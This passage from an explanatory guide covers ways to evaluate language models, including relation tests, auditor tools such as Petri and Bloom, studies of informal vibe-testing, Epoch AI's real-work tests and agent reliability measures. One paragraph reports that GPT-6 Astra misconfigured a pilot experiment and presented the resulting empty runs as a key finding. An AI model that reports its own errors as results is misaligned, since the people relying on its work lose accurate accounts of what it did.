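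The group then took the 99,099 failed tests it had selected and ran each one nine more times. Only 28% failed on all ten runs, and 62% failed on at least six. The other 38% failed on half the runs or fewer, so a single run is weak evidence about any one question, though the paper concludes that random variation is not a major concern. The group did not rerun the tests that had passed, some of which would presumably have failed on another attempt.

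These weaknesses matter less when the aim is to detect a change. Terragni recommends that a team building a product start with five to ten relations specific to that product, run them whenever the model or prompt changes, and watch the failure rate. A garbled question will be garbled on every run, so it adds about the same number of false alarms each time. False alarms from comparing answers vary more, because a new model may phrase its answers differently. The team also needs many tests, because even with 500 per version and a failure rate of about 18%, a difference of less than about five points could easily be chance. Comparing the two versions question by question would narrow that margin.

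A software engineer can usually trace a failing test to a line of code and fix it. Terragni points out that a fault in a language model may lie in its parameters, which the team often cannot change. The team can instead rewrite the prompt or filter the output, but then has to rerun all the tests to see whether the change caused other failures.

### Letting a model ask the questions

Relation tests alter existing questions. An auditing model can write its own questions and adapt them to the replies, as the simulated user in FIGS does when it pressures a model over five messages.

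In 2025, Anthropic released two open-source tools for evaluating model behaviour, Petri and Bloom. With Petri, a researcher describes a situation in ordinary language. An auditor model then plays the user and simulates any software tools over several turns, and a judge model scores the conversation. Bloom starts with one behaviour, such as sycophancy, generates many scenarios meant to bring it out, and measures how often it appears. Petri is therefore better suited to searching for problems, and Bloom to measuring a known one.

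Also in 2025, *Stress-Testing Model Specs*, by Jifan Zhang and colleagues, used disagreement between models to find unclear rules in developers' written guidelines for model behaviour. They generated more than 300,000 requests that forced a choice between two values, such as fairness to customers and profit for a business, and gave them to twelve models. Where the answers differed sharply, the cause was often a gap or contradiction in the guidelines. Vendrow and colleagues found flawed benchmark questions in a similar way, by reading the ones that models missed.

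These tools can run far more conversations than a person could. But the rates they report apply to scenarios that a model wrote to provoke a behaviour, not to ordinary users' conversations. They also depend on a model grader, with all the faults described earlier. Most of their tests so far concern conduct, such as deception or flattery, which the grader can judge from the conversation alone. Factual questions raise the oracle problem again, because an auditor that asks about drug doses needs the correct doses to check the answers against.

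Anyone with two chat models can try a small version of this by asking one to write 20 follow-up questions for the other. They should still read the replies themselves, at least until they know how often the grader is wrong.

### How people compare models by hand

Many users choose between models by running their own informal tests, often called "vibe-testing". Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) surveyed 51 volunteers about this practice for *From Feelings to Metrics*. Of these, 82% had tested models this way, most often by trying tasks from their own work and comparing replies side by side. When asked how they judged the replies, 92% chose correctness, 59% clarity and 41% fit with the way they work.

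The researchers recruited the volunteers on social media, and only 6% were not technical. Most of the volunteers (86%) had used a model that felt significantly different from what its benchmark scores suggested. This shows that the impression is common among such users, but it doesn't show that the impression is accurate.

Itzhak and colleagues also collected 40 public comparisons of models from blogs, forums, news sites and video reviews. They used two models to extract the individual tests and corrected the results by hand. The reviewers differed in what they valued in a reply and in what they asked, such as how much context they gave. Two reviewers who disagree about a model may therefore both be right about how well it works for their own use.

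The researchers then tried to measure how much these choices matter. They wrote descriptions of four imaginary programmers and took 100 problems from each of two programming benchmarks. Each problem came in its original wording, in a neutral rewording, and in versions rewritten for each programmer. If only one of two models solved a problem, that model won. Otherwise, judges compared the replies by the programmer's supposed criteria. The table shows how often GPT-5.1 beat GPT-OSS-20B, a much smaller open model, on one of the benchmarks.

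| Imaginary user | Original prompts, % | Neutral rewording, % | Personalised prompts, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 3 | 6 | 77 |
| Intermediate learner | 1 | 2 | 55 |
| AI researcher | 8 | 10 | 43 |
| Advanced developer | 91 | 93 | 58 |

The original prompts were the same for all four users, so the difference between 3% and 91% comes from the criteria alone. GPT-5.1 tended to give brief replies focused on the solution, while GPT-OSS-20B explained more, like a tutor. A benchmark that checks only whether the code works would not show this difference.

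GPT-5.1 went from losing nearly every comparison to winning about three-quarters of them when personalised prompts presented the user as a beginner. Neutral rewording had almost no effect, so the change in wording alone did not cause this. The size of the effect varied by model. Gemini 3 Pro's win rate against the small Gemma-3 4B rose from 48% to 93% for the beginner, while the win rate between two sizes of Qwen-3 stayed at 54%.

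But the judges were models, and for this pair they included the two models being compared. GPT-5.1 also rewrote the prompts in one version of the experiment, although the researchers report mostly similar results when Qwen3-32B did it. Six graduate students checked a small sample of the judgments. On the original prompts, they agreed with the model judges 89% of the time, but those comparisons had been selected to be fairly easy. Only eight comparisons used personalised prompts, and on those agreement was low and the result inconclusive. The experiment therefore gives reasonable support to the finding that criteria can reverse a preference, but much less to the effect of personalised prompts. Rewriting a prompt also changed its length, context and constraints together, so it is unclear which of these mattered.

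A person comparing two models can avoid several of these problems by writing down her criteria first, hiding the models' names while she reads, and recording correctness separately from style. If she doesn't separate the two, she may accept a wrong answer because its explanation is pleasant. She should also include the background she would normally give, since a question without it may favour a model whose default style happens to suit her.

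### Benchmark scores and real work

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single index. Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on it in November 2026 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch also tests models on tasks from its own work and grades the results by hand. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports on six models, including the two in its title, which lead the index. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

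In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, the researcher Anson Ho proposed choosing tasks that people regularly do at work, judging how well AI does them, and repeating the test to track its progress. He tried this on his own job, and the AI failed every task. Epoch later expanded his hand test into a larger collection of tasks that includes graphic design and planning research.

In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) score work by the share of a marking scheme it satisfies, using the standards Epoch applies to its employees. A score of 100% means that Epoch could hand the task over to a model. The leaders in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65%, which is still a failure because Epoch would reject or revise such work from a person. A 65% score also doesn't mean that the model has saved 65% of the effort, since the points it missed may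 be the hardest.

GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but set their word budgets so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about what the models could do. The report may have looked complete, and an automatic grader might have missed the problem, but someone who understood the experiment would see that the main conclusion came from an error in the setup.

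Hong and colleagues give several reasons why benchmark scores can overstate how much useful work a model can do. Benchmarks tend to use tasks that are easy to grade, developers sometimes train models to do well on them, and benchmark makers often aim to distinguish new models from old ones rather than models from people. In Epoch's tests, models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding, than on tasks that called for judgment.

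Epoch's results are good evidence that a model can rank first on a benchmark index and still fall short on a particular employer's work. But the tasks all come from one research group, so someone who mainly needs translations or legal summaries would have to test the models on those.

A test suite built from real tasks also needs maintenance. Epoch removed a simple charting task because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and the group now partly automates that step. Removing the task makes sense for a collection meant to track what models cannot yet do, but someone who depends on those charts should keep it, because a later version of the model could get worse at it.

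### Measuring reliability itself

Hand tests and most benchmarks assess only a model's reply, but models increasingly work as agents, which take a series of actions such as searching files or placing orders. One wrong step can ruin the whole task. If an agent gets each step of a ten-step task right 98% of the time, and the errors are independent, it completes only about 82% of such tasks without a mistake (0.98¹⁰).

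Sayash Kapoor, Arvind Narayanan and colleagues at Princeton proposed in 2026 that evaluators measure an agent's reliability separately from its accuracy. Their measures cover whether the agent behaves the same way on repeated runs (consistency), whether it performs as well when wording or conditions change in ways that should not matter (robustness), how well its stated confidence matches its success (predictability), and how much harm its failures do (safety). They found that the reliability of the agents they tested had improved much less than their accuracy. Models have advanced quickly since then, so the tests need to be repeated on newer ones.

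A hand tester can measure consistency and robustness by repeating and rewording questions. To measure predictability, she can ask the model for a confidence level with each answer and compare those levels with the results. If only 12 of 20 answers given with 90% confidence are correct, the confidence levels are a bad guide to which answers she should check. If 18 are correct and most of the low-confidence answers are wrong, she can spend her time checking the low-confidence ones. This would make the model more useful without improving its accuracy.

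Someone testing an assistant by hand can also easily note how serious each mistake would have been for them, as well as counting mistakes. An average can hide this. A travel assistant that gets one booking in fifty wrong may be acceptable if the error is a poor seat, but not if it is the wrong date.

### Choosing a method

A hand test is enough when the user can check the answers and a mistake would do little harm. For example, someone may want to know whether a model can tidy their notes, or which of two models explains a subject in a way they like. A hand test is also enough to refute a broad claim, and it is the best way to discover which faults deserve a larger test, as happened with the car wash question.

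An automated suite is worth building once a tester expects to ask the same questions repeatedly. If a hand test takes an hour each time, and a suite takes five hours to build and ten minutes to check after each run, the suite saves 50 minutes per run and makes up for its building time after six runs. A company that builds a product on a chat model will reach six runs quickly, because it should test every change of model, prompt or settings.

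A suite is also worth building when the acceptable failure rate is low. Ruling out a failure rate above 1%, at 95% confidence, takes about 300 independent trials without a failure, and few people would grade that many carefully by hand. The suite should include questions with known answers, matched pairs and a few relations, because relations alone miss errors that stay the same in every version. A list of abilities like the one in CheckList helps fill gaps in coverage. The tester should save the exact inputs, read a sample of passes as well as failures, and keep some questions out of the suite until the end.

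Published evaluations are better than hand tests when a user can't judge the answers herself, needs to compare many models, or worries about failures too rare or too harmful to look for by hand. A patient shouldn't trust an assistant about drug interactions just because it answered ten familiar questions well. Before relying on a published result, a user should check that it covers the same model version and similar tasks, and find out who or what graded the answers. For example, a multiple-choice medical benchmark is weak evidence about an assistant that has to ask patients what else they are taking.

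Published scores can usually narrow the choice of model to two or three. The user can then give each one 20 tasks from her recent work, including several that went wrong last time. If the results are close, as they often will be with only 20 tasks, she may as well choose the cheapest.
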